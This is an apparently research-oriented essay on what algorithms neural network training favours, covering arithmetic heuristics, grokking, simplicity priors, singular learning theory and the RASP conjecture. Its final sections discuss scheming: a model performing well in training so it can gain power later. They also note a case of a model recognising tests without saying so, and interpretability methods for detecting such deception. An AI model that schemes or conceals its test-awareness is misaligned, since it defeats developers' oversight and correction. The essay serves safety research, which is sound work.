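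The models didn't keep a running record of where each object was. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the end of the text detected whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for the box holding each mentioned object were right less than 30% of the time. Nor was there any sign that successive layers worked through the events in order. The model gathers the relevant information all at once, when it reaches the question. Tang and colleagues suspect that it doesn't need step-by-step tracking because the text names every object that moves.

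Removal works in an especially crude way. A sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" leaves a tag on the jar, and the tag makes the model less likely to name a jar in *any* box. Erasing the tag made the model list the jar again. In the standard test every object appears only once, so this heuristic never causes a mistake there. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would fail in three new situations, and measured how often the models wrongly left the object out:

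| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| The text removes a pill from Box 0, and Box 3 also holds a pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The first situation is a little unfair, since a human reader might assume that the writer had mixed up the boxes, but the other two have clear answers. The larger model nearly always handled the third, so scale can remove some of these failures. Internal evidence helped here because the researchers used the mechanism to find errors that the existing test couldn't reveal.

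### Consistency in current models

Most of these models are small or a few years old. For the strongest models of late 2026, the evidence about reliability is better than the evidence about mechanisms. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

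The five best of 18 models completed 96% to 98% of tasks correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they could do the tasks, but not every time.

Part of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed its original version at least once in four tries, so the exam is harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be.

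The exam measures outputs and doesn't identify mechanisms. A model might be inconsistent because its method is a heuristic, because it picks its words partly at random, or because it misreads the picture. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

### Why text may not reward exact methods

Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 95%. Raising this to 100% would lower the average log loss by only about 0.000007 bits per token. Learning almost any common pattern of English would lower it more. Exact addition probably helps more than a count of explicit sums suggests, because tables and citations can also require it, but the benefit is still small.

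As in regression, the returns also shrink as a method improves. When a model adds two numbers with random digits, the second column to the right of a given column affects the carry into it 10% of the time, the third 1% and the fourth 0.1%. Taking each further column into account therefore removes about a tenth as many errors as the one before. Text also contains mistakes, so even the Bayes-optimal predictor of text would sometimes assign a noticeable probability to a wrong sum.

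Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The heuristics already explained most of its performance at step 23,000, and further training gradually refined them. The model did not go through a grokking-like shift to a general method.

How numbers are split into tokens may matter too. Column addition works on individual digits, but a model that receives 226 as one token doesn't get its digits separately. Nikankin and colleagues note that models with a token for each digit might learn a different method.

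### Written steps and tools

A model can follow an exact method when it writes out the steps, even if it doesn't use that method in a single forward pass. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. That procedure is correct, but it isn't how the model computed the sum internally.

Writing out steps can extend a language model's computation beyond what its layers do in one pass. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the number of steps can grow even though the number of layers is fixed. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) concludes that many tasks involving real source code need more state tracking than current language models can express or have learned.

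They also make each step easier. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses written column addition. Each line gives two digits and the incoming carry, then their sum, the digit to write and the outgoing carry. A model can complete 6 + 8 + 1 = 15 without using the other columns. There are only 200 combinations of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so a memorized table is enough for each step, and the written procedure joins the steps into a method that works for numbers of any length.

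Tang and colleagues suggest that writing helps with box puzzles because the model then has to retain each change over a shorter stretch of text. The model's record of which box an object left weakens as more events follow.

When a model writes out a sum column by column, its chance of making an error grows with the number of columns. If it gets each column right 99.9% of the time, it will get every column right in 99% of ten-digit sums but only 37% of 1,000-digit sums. Using a calculator or a short program avoids this buildup of errors because ordinary software does the arithmetic, but the model still has to choose the right calculation and copy the numbers correctly.

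## Theories of which algorithm training selects

Most of the explanations so far cover a single task. For example, the small benefit of exact addition for predicting text can't explain why some sorting networks need one attention layer and others need two. Researchers have also proposed more general accounts and tested four of them on trained networks. An account can easily be fitted to known results, so the best tests are those in which the prediction came before the experiment.

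### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, asked why a network that has memorized its training examples later switches to a general method. They use "circuit" for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, and they call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Log loss favors larger logits for the right answers, while weight decay penalizes large weights. When two circuits fit the training data, training should therefore strengthen the more efficient one and weaken the other. Grokking happens when the general circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn.

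Researchers can test the theory by varying the size of the training set. A general circuit for addition already handles any new question, so it does not need larger weights when training examples are added. A memorizing circuit does, because it has to store each new answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching a given logit takes a weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of 30 for the general circuit and √D for the memorizing circuit, where D is the number of training examples. The two are then equally efficient at D = 900. Training should favor the memorizing circuit below this critical dataset size and the general circuit above it.

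Varma and colleagues drew several predictions from this argument. If a network that has already grokked is trained further on a dataset smaller than the critical size, it should go back to memorizing, which they call "ungrokking". This switch should happen abruptly as the dataset shrinks. The final accuracy shouldn't depend on the strength of weight decay, because that strength doesn't affect which circuit needs less weight. The theory also allows, but doesn't require, "semi-grokking", in which a network trained near the critical size ends up with a mixture of both circuits and middling accuracy.

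They tested the predictions on one-layer transformers that add modulo 113. To measure the weight norm that memorization alone requires, they trained networks on random answers, which no general method can fit. As the number of training examples grew, the norm needed for a given logit rose in these networks and stayed flat in networks that used the general method.

In the ungrokking experiments, networks trained first on all 12,769 questions and then on a small subset. Accuracy dropped from high to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. Semi-grokking was harder to produce. At least six of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training questions ended in semi-grokking.

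Ungrokking is an impressive prediction because Varma and colleagues knew of no earlier report of it. Networks often forget old material when trained on something new, but that alone wouldn't lead anyone to expect a sharp threshold that doesn't depend on weight decay. However, the theory doesn't give the critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues had to estimate it from experiments, and it varied with the random seed.

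The theory relies on weight decay, although grokking sometimes happens without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect. The theory also assumes that no circuits lie between the memorizing and general ones. The network that He, Wang and colleagues trained on addition modulo 23 doesn't fit this assumption well, because its memorizing solution was already a noisy version of the circular one.

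### A prior over functions

Another approach is to measure which functions a network computes before training, when its weights are random. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) did this for functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity, K, by writing its 128 outputs as a string and calculating how far a standard compression method could shorten it.

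The probability that a random network computed a given function was roughly proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity in bits, so each extra bit halved the probability. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K, which cancels this decline. A random network is therefore about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, whereas a function chosen uniformly at random from all functions would almost certainly be complex.

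Mingard and colleagues also weakened the bias toward simple functions by widening the spread of the random weights. They trained networks with narrow and wide spreads on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. Both kinds fit the training inputs perfectly, but the less biased networks did much worse on new inputs when the target function was simple. When the target was very complex, both did badly. Even the less biased networks were about 10²⁵ times as likely to compute one of the simplest functions as an average one, so generalizing well on simple targets requires an even stronger preference for simplicity. This experiment is more convincing than a correlation because the researchers changed the bias and saw the effect on generalization.

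They then predicted what training would produce. A function that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m, so its chance of being learned should be proportional to

2^(−K) × (1 − ε)^m.

Suppose a function is wrong on 5% of inputs but is five bits simpler than the correct one, so its probability before training is 32 times as high. The chance that it fits 64 examples is 0.95⁶⁴, or 3.8%. Multiplying 32 by 0.038 gives a ratio of 1.2, so the network is slightly more likely to learn the faulty function than the correct one. With 100 examples, the ratio falls to 0.19. Mingard and colleagues made predictions for real networks by using the measured prior and grouping functions by complexity. The predicted distributions closely matched those from 1,000 training runs.

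A prior over functions explains how training can settle on a heuristic, but not why it produces one algorithm rather than another that computes the same function. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both compute modular addition, so the prior doesn't distinguish between them. The calculation also requires knowing the target function in advance, and Mingard and colleagues couldn't carry it out in full for image recognition because there are far too many functions.

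### What counts as simple

A function's complexity depends on the language used to describe it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with numbers modulo 19. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to guess f(0). The obvious rule, f(x) = x, gives 0. But the rule

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

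fits the same three points and gives 9. It looks contrived only because our notation makes it long, and in a language with a single symbol for it, it would be the shorter rule. More generally, any set of probabilities can be turned into a code that gives likelier functions shorter names, so every possible bias is a bias toward simplicity in *some* language.

Mingard and colleagues report that other complexity measures give similar results on Boolean functions, so the objection matters less there. It matters more when the candidates are programs, as it did in the loss–complexity model of Wurgaft and colleagues.

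Which functions are simple may also depend on the kind of network. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers and plain MLPs to report whether half of the input bits contained an odd number of ones, without telling them which half. The transformers coped better with wrong labels but struggled on long inputs even with plenty of data, while the MLPs kept improving on long inputs as the data grew. Architecture may not be the only cause of these differences, because at the same width setting the transformers had about 35 times as many weights, and only they used weight decay.

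Even if researchers agreed on how to measure simplicity, a simple solution might not be reliable. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, point out that the classical theorems connect good generalization to the simplicity of the class of models a learner can choose from. No comparable theorem covers the simplicity of the one model it ends up with. In the experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues, on long lists, networks that needed only one attention layer did worse than two-stage networks at sorting but better at finding the minimum.

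### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures the simplicity of a setting of the weights by how freely the weights can vary. It is a theory of Bayesian inference, in which a learner considers every possible setting of the weights and gives more probability to those that fit the data. For large n, the probability concentrates around solutions with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

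nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average log loss, and λ is the learning coefficient. λ is defined by the volume of the region of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. When ε is small, halving it divides this volume by 2^λ. A low λ means that many changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

For a model with two weights, a and b, and a loss of a² + b², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc. Halving ε halves the disc's area, so λ, the power of ε to which the region's size is proportional, is 1. If the loss is only a², b can take any value and the region is a strip. Halving ε divides the strip's width by √2, so λ is ½. In classical statistical models, λ is always half the number of weights, but in neural networks it can be far lower.

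The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with log n. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 20, and another has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 100. The second solution's loss term is lower by 0.01n, but its complexity term is higher by 80 log n. The simpler solution therefore has the lower total until n reaches about 91,000, after which the more accurate one does.

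Carroll and colleagues used this tradeoff to explain why regression networks switch from ridge regression to memorizing. Other researchers had already observed the switch, so the explanation came after the fact, although the measured values of λ provided a separate check. Grokking doesn't fit this pattern, because the network moves from a complex solution to a simpler one with about the same training loss, and the two-term formula favors the simpler one from the start. Carroll and colleagues note that smaller terms omitted from the formula could account for such cases.

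The theory also may not apply to ordinary training, because gradient descent doesn't perform Bayesian inference. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls it "a central open question" whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

### Choosing a solution through the training data

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, put the theory to a test that could have failed. They used a task from earlier work in which small transformers judge strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

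- **Nested** accepts a string only if every parenthesis is properly matched, as in (()).
- **Equal-Count** accepts any string with as many opening as closing parentheses.

The Equal-Count and Nested rules disagree on strings such as ))((, which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but isn't properly nested. The training data contained no such strings, so researchers used them to test which rule each network had learned. On the original data, most of 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The networks' average accuracy on the missing strings was 31%, where 100% would mean that they all followed the Nested rule.

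When two solutions have the same loss, the theory predicts that training favors the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affected λ in networks that had learned one rule or the other. Strings like (()))), which are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, raised λ for Nested and hardly changed it for Equal-Count, so adding more of them should push training toward Equal-Count. All 100 networks trained on data with more of these strings learned Equal-Count, and they averaged 0.4% accuracy on the missing strings.

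This result wasn't obvious in advance. A surplus of two is the smallest possible imbalance in a string of even length, so these strings could plausibly have been hard for Equal-Count too.

A second change to the data was a less successful test of the theory. Wang and Murfet added strings that they expected to raise λ for Equal-Count, but λ fell for both solutions, and much further for Nested. The relative change still favored Nested, and average accuracy rose to about 50%, so they had forecast the right direction for the wrong reason. They suggest that the method, which estimates the effect of very small changes to the data, may break down for larger ones.

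Another test used a language model with 3 million parameters. An "induction" circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Giving zero weight during training to the tokens most closely tied to this circuit almost entirely prevented it from forming, and giving them four times the usual weight made it form sooner. These results are less surprising, since the circuit helps to predict many of those tokens.

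### The RASP conjecture

The RASP conjecture addresses a narrower question, whether a transformer trained on short inputs will stay correct on longer ones. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduced it using a restricted version of the RASP language whose programs have no loops or branches. The conjecture is that transformers are likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short program of this kind solves the task at every length. The reasoning is that such a program doesn't change with the length of the input, and that training finds short programs more easily than long ones.

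Copying a string shows what the restriction rules out. If no symbol repeats, the network can copy the string in two steps. First, each position records the symbol before it. Then, after writing a B, the network finds the position that recorded a B and writes the symbol at that position. If B occurs twice, two positions match and the method fails. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists general copying, addition and parity as tasks with no known program in this language, and transformers have trouble generalizing to longer inputs on all three.

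The 2023 study used the conjecture to train transformers from scratch that generalized well to longer inputs on parity and addition, which no one had managed before. According to a rival theory, a network learns the lowest-degree polynomial that fits its data. The study describes a case in which this theory makes the wrong prediction and the conjecture makes the right one.

Later researchers turned to C-RASP, a version based on counting, because they can often prove whether a task has a C-RASP program. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes it as the best predictor of length generalization so far. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no algorithm can compute, in general, how long the training inputs must be for a network to generalize. The required length can grow faster than any computable function of the program's size,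 though it is at most exponential for a restricted part of the language. This makes the conjecture hard to refute, because a network that trains on inputs of length 50 and fails at length 100 might have succeeded with longer training inputs.

### Extracting the programs

A network could generalize without running anything like the program that the conjecture relies on. Huang and colleagues tested this by extracting programs from many trained transformers, as they did for sorting. Before pruning, the extracted program is an exact translation of the network if layer normalization behaves like a fixed linear step, but it can be very long. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced this to three lines, which count the symbols and output the most common one. For a one-layer network trained on the same task, pruning reduced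 a 56-line program to an equivalent of those three lines.

The networks were trained on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested on lengths up to 150. Extracting a program from a network counted as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs, so even a successfully extracted program may miss part of what the network does.

| Kind of task | Networks handled longer inputs | Programs extracted | Networks failed on longer inputs | Programs extracted |
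|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

A formal language here is a set of strings that follow a fixed rule, such as correctly matched brackets. In most cases where networks generalized, they contained a short program.

A failed extraction is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues take it as a sign that a network relies on heuristics or on a tangled computation, which is plausible for the six tasks on which networks failed at longer lengths. But extraction also failed for five languages that networks had learned to handle at longer lengths. The extraction method itself can cause the failure. It worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but not up to 3 deep, where replacing layer normalization with a linear step changed the network's answers too much.

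When Huang and colleagues required a match only on the training lengths, they could extract programs from some of the networks that failed on longer inputs. Those networks had a readable procedure that worked only on short inputs. They still could not extract programs from the others.

Training also may not find a short program even when one exists. Architecture and random seed affected whether the networks generalized, even on the same task. Huang and colleagues extracted a short program for sorting, yet many of the sorting networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained failed on long lists. Part of the difference may come from the training data, since Gatmiry and colleagues usually trained on lists of a single length.

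### Forecasts and explanations after the fact

The accounts differ in what researchers must know before they can make a prediction:

| Account | What researchers must know first | What it predicts | Did the prediction come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | Two candidate circuits, and that training uses weight decay | Which circuit wins as the training set grows or shrinks | Yes for ungrokking, no for grokking |
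| Simplicity prior | The architecture, the spread of the starting weights and the target function | How complex the learned functions are across many seeds | The calculation didn't use the trained networks |
| Singular learning theory | The data, and trained examples of each candidate solution | Which solution becomes more common when the data change | Yes for parentheses, no for the switch from ridge regression to memorizing |
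| RASP conjecture | A short program for the task | Whether networks handle longer inputs | Yes for parity and addition, no for the extracted programs |

None of the four theories uses the random seed, so at best they predict what share of runs will reach a solution. Only the simplicity prior depends on the starting weights, and only on their overall spread, so it cannot predict that slightly larger starting weights in one layer can decide which solution sorting networks learn. The theories also do not account for the finding, from work on graph connectivity, that training examples beyond a network's capacity can strengthen a heuristic.

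A more serious limit is that efficiency and the learning coefficient can only be used to compare algorithms that researchers already know about. Varma and colleagues knew that their networks could memorize or add on circles, and Wang and Murfet had trained networks that followed each rule. The simplicity prior avoids this limit because it covers every function, but it can do so only in tiny problems, and it does not distinguish between algorithms that compute the same function. In early 2023, a researcher who knew only the Clock could have measured its efficiency or its learning coefficient, but could not have learned from either number that the Pizza existed.

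## Arguments about inner search and scheming in more capable systems

AI safety researchers want to predict the strategy of a system that nobody has built yet, so theories that compare known algorithms are of limited use to them. Testing can't settle which strategy a system uses, because two systems can behave alike on every test and differ later, as the single-stage and two-stage sorting networks did when their lists got longer. Those networks failed by giving wrong answers, but a more capable system might work competently toward something its developers never intended.

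A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained network that itself searches for ways to meet an objective, for example by predicting where several plans would lead and choosing the best. Its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines *scheming* as performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for the system itself or for other AIs. A schemer must understand that it is in training, have a goal beyond the current task, and conclude that good behavior now will serve that goal. A mesa-optimizer need not scheme, since a chess network could search for checkmates and have no goal beyond the game. But a schemer has to plan, so scheming can arise only if training produces networks that can plan.

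Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation and has been through standard training.

### Does training favor search?

The usual argument for expecting mesa-optimizers is that search is compact. A list of good moves for every chess position would be enormous, while a program that tries moves and scores the results can be short. If training favors short programs, it should tend to find search.

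In 2022, skeptics replied that people favor short programs because programmers' time is scarce, a reason that doesn't apply to gradient descent. Bogosort, one of the shortest sorting programs, shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, which takes about 21 trillion shuffles on average for 16 different numbers. A network has a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of arithmetic in each, and training adjusts the weights to give the best answers within those limits. Any computation used to compare plans can't be used for a better direct rule. The skeptics therefore expect a trained network to work more like a thermostat, which turns a reading straight into an action, than like a program that lists its options.

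Defenders of the search hypothesis answer that this counts only the crudest kind of search. They define general-purpose search as any procedure that takes problems from a broad class and returns plans that solve them. Efficient versions rarely try every option. For example, A* uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which routes to explore, and people break a hard problem into easier ones. These methods work on many kinds of problem, so a network could learn them once and reuse them, which would *save* capacity.

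Part of this dispute is about the word "search". The skeptics mean a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best, while the defenders define it loosely enough to include solving equations by elimination, which never considers a wrong answer. In linear regression, gradient descent moves through candidate coefficients and matrix inversion calculates the best ones directly, yet both minimize the same error. For safety, it matters more whether the network could apply its procedure to a new goal, which a general planner could do much more easily than a collection of direct rules.

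Other researchers expect networks to learn heuristics that contain fragments of search. They compare a network to a grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on intuitions shaped by years of slower calculation. A transformer goes through its layers once per token, so to repeat a step within that pass, it must store copies of the same mechanism in several layers. The researchers think this duplication wastes space.

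The researchers also predicted that trained networks wouldn't rediscover the textbook method for the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10, one item weighs 6 and is worth 30, and two others each weigh 5 and are worth 24. Taking the item with the most value per unit of weight gives 30 and leaves no room for another, while the two lighter items give 48. The textbook method finds the best answer by filling in a table of solutions to smaller problems. One critic objected that a network with enough layers might fill in the table step by step.

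### What the small networks show about search

If the skeptics claim that gradient descent never produces search, the Sokoban network is a counterexample. It even took extra time to plan when delays carried a reward penalty. Training can therefore favor search when the better plan gains more reward than the extra computation loses.

The budget argument is more plausible as a claim about degree, but small networks are a poor test of it. Many of these networks had more layers than they needed, so they could use an extra one without taking capacity from anything else. Capacity is much scarcer in a language model that has to predict every kind of text. The skeptics would expect such a model to use heuristics, as Llama3-8B does for arithmetic. But addition doesn't require search, so those heuristics are evidence against exact methods and only weak evidence about planning.

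There is much less evidence for *general-purpose* search. Each of the networks that search learned a single task or game, so it had little opportunity to reuse its search elsewhere. Even within chess, the parts of the network that mattered for look-ahead varied with the type of position. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) showed that their route-finding models could find shortest paths on new maps but failed on longer problems. The models had learned more than a set of memorized routes, but not a procedure that keeps working when it needs more steps.

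A mixture of simple rules and search best describes these results, but that view is also the easiest to defend because it covers almost anything between a thermostat and a full tree search. The point about copied machinery is easier to test because it implies that networks that can reuse the same weights should learn cleaner search than those that can't. The recurrent Sokoban network seems to have a more unified procedure than the chess transformer, but this is only one comparison, and the two games are very different.

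If the point is right, it offers little reassurance about models that reason in writing, because they reuse the same layers for every token they write.

### Counting the ways to scheme

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training scores its behavior. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well. It must want the coins, the reward, or something that closely tracks them. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness in the distant future, since any of these could give it a reason to collect coins now. According to the strict counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer, because more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers.

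Carlsmith doesn't accept that inference, because training may not be equally likely to produce each model. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor guide to where he ate. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument, in which many routes lead to scheming, so scheming deserves serious consideration unless there is a good reason to think training avoids it. He calls this version "unprincipled and informal", but thinks some form of counting underlies most of the other arguments for scheming.

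Critics of counting arguments say they provide no evidence, because the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. The seven-bit functions that Mingard and colleagues studied illustrate the objection. Training on 64 of the 128 inputs leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the data perfectly, and on average these functions are right on only half of the other inputs. Trained networks did much better than that when the target was simple, so training doesn't produce all the fitting functions with equal probability.

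Some defenders reply that they meant to count programs or weight settings, not functions. Some functions correspond to far more of these than others. The seven-bit experiments also support this reply, because sampling random weights predicted the results of training quite accurately. Counting can therefore be informative if researchers count the right things.

Nobody in this exchange produced such a count for scheming, and the claim that more weight settings lead to scheming than to wanting the coins could easily be false. The critics have refuted the strict argument in its simplest form, but they haven't shown that scheming is unlikely. The hazy argument is now mostly a reason not to dismiss the possibility, and it can't support a particular probability.

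Carlsmith also points out that training can overcome a very large imbalance between schemer-like goals and other goals. Suppose that, among goals that earn high reward, 2¹⁰⁰ are schemer-like for every one that is not, and that each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred steps would then be enough to overcome the imbalance, and a large training run may have more than a million. But those steps must favor non-schemers, and differences in reward can't produce that preference if schemers and non-schemers earn exactly the same reward.

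### Simplicity against speed

Simplicity might favor schemers, because training could select the simplest of the many goals that lead to scheming. Carlsmith mostly measures simplicity by the number of parameters a network needs for an algorithm. Using fewer parameters could help a model earn more reward by freeing the rest for other uses. Training might also favor simpler solutions even when they earn no more reward.

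He estimates that the saving is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion weights devotes at most 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights on average, or one millionth of the network. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it. The saving can come only from the weights that make one concept rather than another the model's goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one weight per bit, the saving is at most 50 weights, or one part in 20 billion.

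A strong preference for simple goals would also imply that if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training a model to collect gold coins should produce a schemer with that goal. Carlsmith doubts this strange prediction, partly because it ignores the path that training takes.

Speed counts against schemers because they need extra computation to work out why good behavior serves their goal and to watch for chances to stop behaving well, some of which may be traps set by developers. Carlsmith imagines a network that can carry out 10,000 steps in sequence and a schemer that uses ten of them, or 0.1%, to decide to behave, while having a simpler goal saves it 0.0001% of its weights. He guesses that the extra computation matters more, though he calls this a toy calculation.

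The thousandfold difference is less informative than it looks, because a given percentage of weights may affect a model's performance much more or less than the same percentage of computation. The ten steps might also run in parallel with useful work. Carlsmith adds that if training puts little pressure on a model to get the last bit of reward, both effects could be too small to matter.

Some of the premises concern what training selects, and small-task results bear on these to varying degrees:

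| Premise | Small-task evidence |
|---|---|
| Training chooses evenly among functions that fit the data | False for seven-bit functions |
| Training favors solutions that use fewer weights | Not in modular addition, where weight decay favors many small weights over a few large ones |
| Training has preferences beyond the training loss | True for strings of parentheses, where most networks learned one of two rules that fit equally well |
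| Extra reasoning costs reward | True for the Sokoban agent when it walks in circles, but spare layers can make extra computation free |
| More weight settings lead to scheming than to wanting what training rewards | None |

Other premises concern whether scheming would work. In the most common story, a model behaves well so that training won't change its goal. Carlsmith points out that training might keep changing the goal anyway, and that the model might never gain enough power to make scheming worthwhile. Experiments on addition or sorting can't test either point, because the networks have no long-term goals to protect.

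### From small tasks to large systems

A researcher who studies a network trained on addition modulo 113 knows the right answer to all 12,769 questions, and the network has one objective. Developers train a large language model on mixed text and then use reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. They can't list the situations the model will meet, and often nobody knows the best strategy.

These differences don't all favor the same outcome. Training on mixed data reduces the benefit of an exact method for any one task, but it also gives a general planner more problems to solve. In reinforcement learning, the model's own behavior affects what it learns from next. Carlsmith expects this training to penalize long-term goals whenever they lead the model to give up reward, until the model understands that it is in training. A schemer would then stop giving up reward, and the penalty would disappear.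 Written reasoning also lets a model do more sequential computation than its depth allows in a single pass.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model applies to another. In the sorting experiments, slightly larger starting weights in one layer were enough to change the usual solution, so how often a solution appears in small experiments tells us almost nothing about how often it appears in large models. Results showing that a network can learn something transfer better. If a network with 1.29 million weights can learn to plan from rewards alone, a much larger one probably can too, although this doesn't show how often it will or what it will plan for.

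Measures of simplicity also leave out how easy a solution is to reach. Some researchers compare this to evolution, which produced eyes but not cameras because each small step toward an eye was useful. In the heavy-ball experiments, a small example of the same problem, training broke down without the stage on plain gradient descent.

A 2025 forum exchange took up the gap between these low-level preferences and traits such as scheming. The post, *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, asks which policy a language model learns when several achieve a similar loss. A commenter questioned whether this was about inductive bias, a learning process's preferences among solutions that fit the data, since researchers usually study inductive bias at a much lower level of abstraction than scheming. The original poster agreed and said they tried to avoid the term for that reason. They want to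 study high-level traits directly, by training a model on a narrow task, measuring how its behavior changes elsewhere, and testing which changes to training alter the result.

The author still expects any theory of high-level traits to be consistent with theories of simpler cases. That seems right, but many incompatible predictions about scheming could meet that requirement. More usefully, the author suggests that models learn a policy more easily when they already have some of the machinery for it. Li, Guo and Andreas found something like this in state tracking, where earlier training on parity led models to use parity in their later solution. Researchers could test whether earlier training has a similar effect on honesty or deception without first deciding which policy is simpler.

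### How researchers could check a prediction

A schemer would try to pass behavioral tests, so researchers would also need evidence from inside the model. Bad behavior wouldn't be enough to identify a schemer either because, as Carlsmith notes, a model that aims only for reward in the current episode might also deceive its developers.

Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have proved hard to obtain. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for such accounts, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that it now concentrates on safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey also reports that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos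 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

One alternative is to translate a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A schemer needs to recognize tests, though a model can recognize them without scheming. The training rewards descriptions for allowing accurate reconstruction, not directly for being true, so the researchers checked their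 main examples with other methods.

Other researchers are more optimistic about reading the network itself. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative responses are counted separately, and that only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined, even by its most generous measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's computation at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

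Nikankin and colleagues labeled most of the neurons that mattered for arithmetic in Llama3-8B. This is real progress, but the labels do not yet amount to an algorithm, and researchers still disagree about how to describe the method those neurons carry out together. Identifying a scheme would be harder, because they would have to show that the model's long-term goal is the reason it behaves well.

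Researchers can test their tools on models they have deliberately made misaligned, since they know what the tools should find. In one such automated test, AI agents that used the text descriptions from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data. The test only measures whether the tools can find a planted problem, and a scheme that arose naturally in training might look different inside the network.
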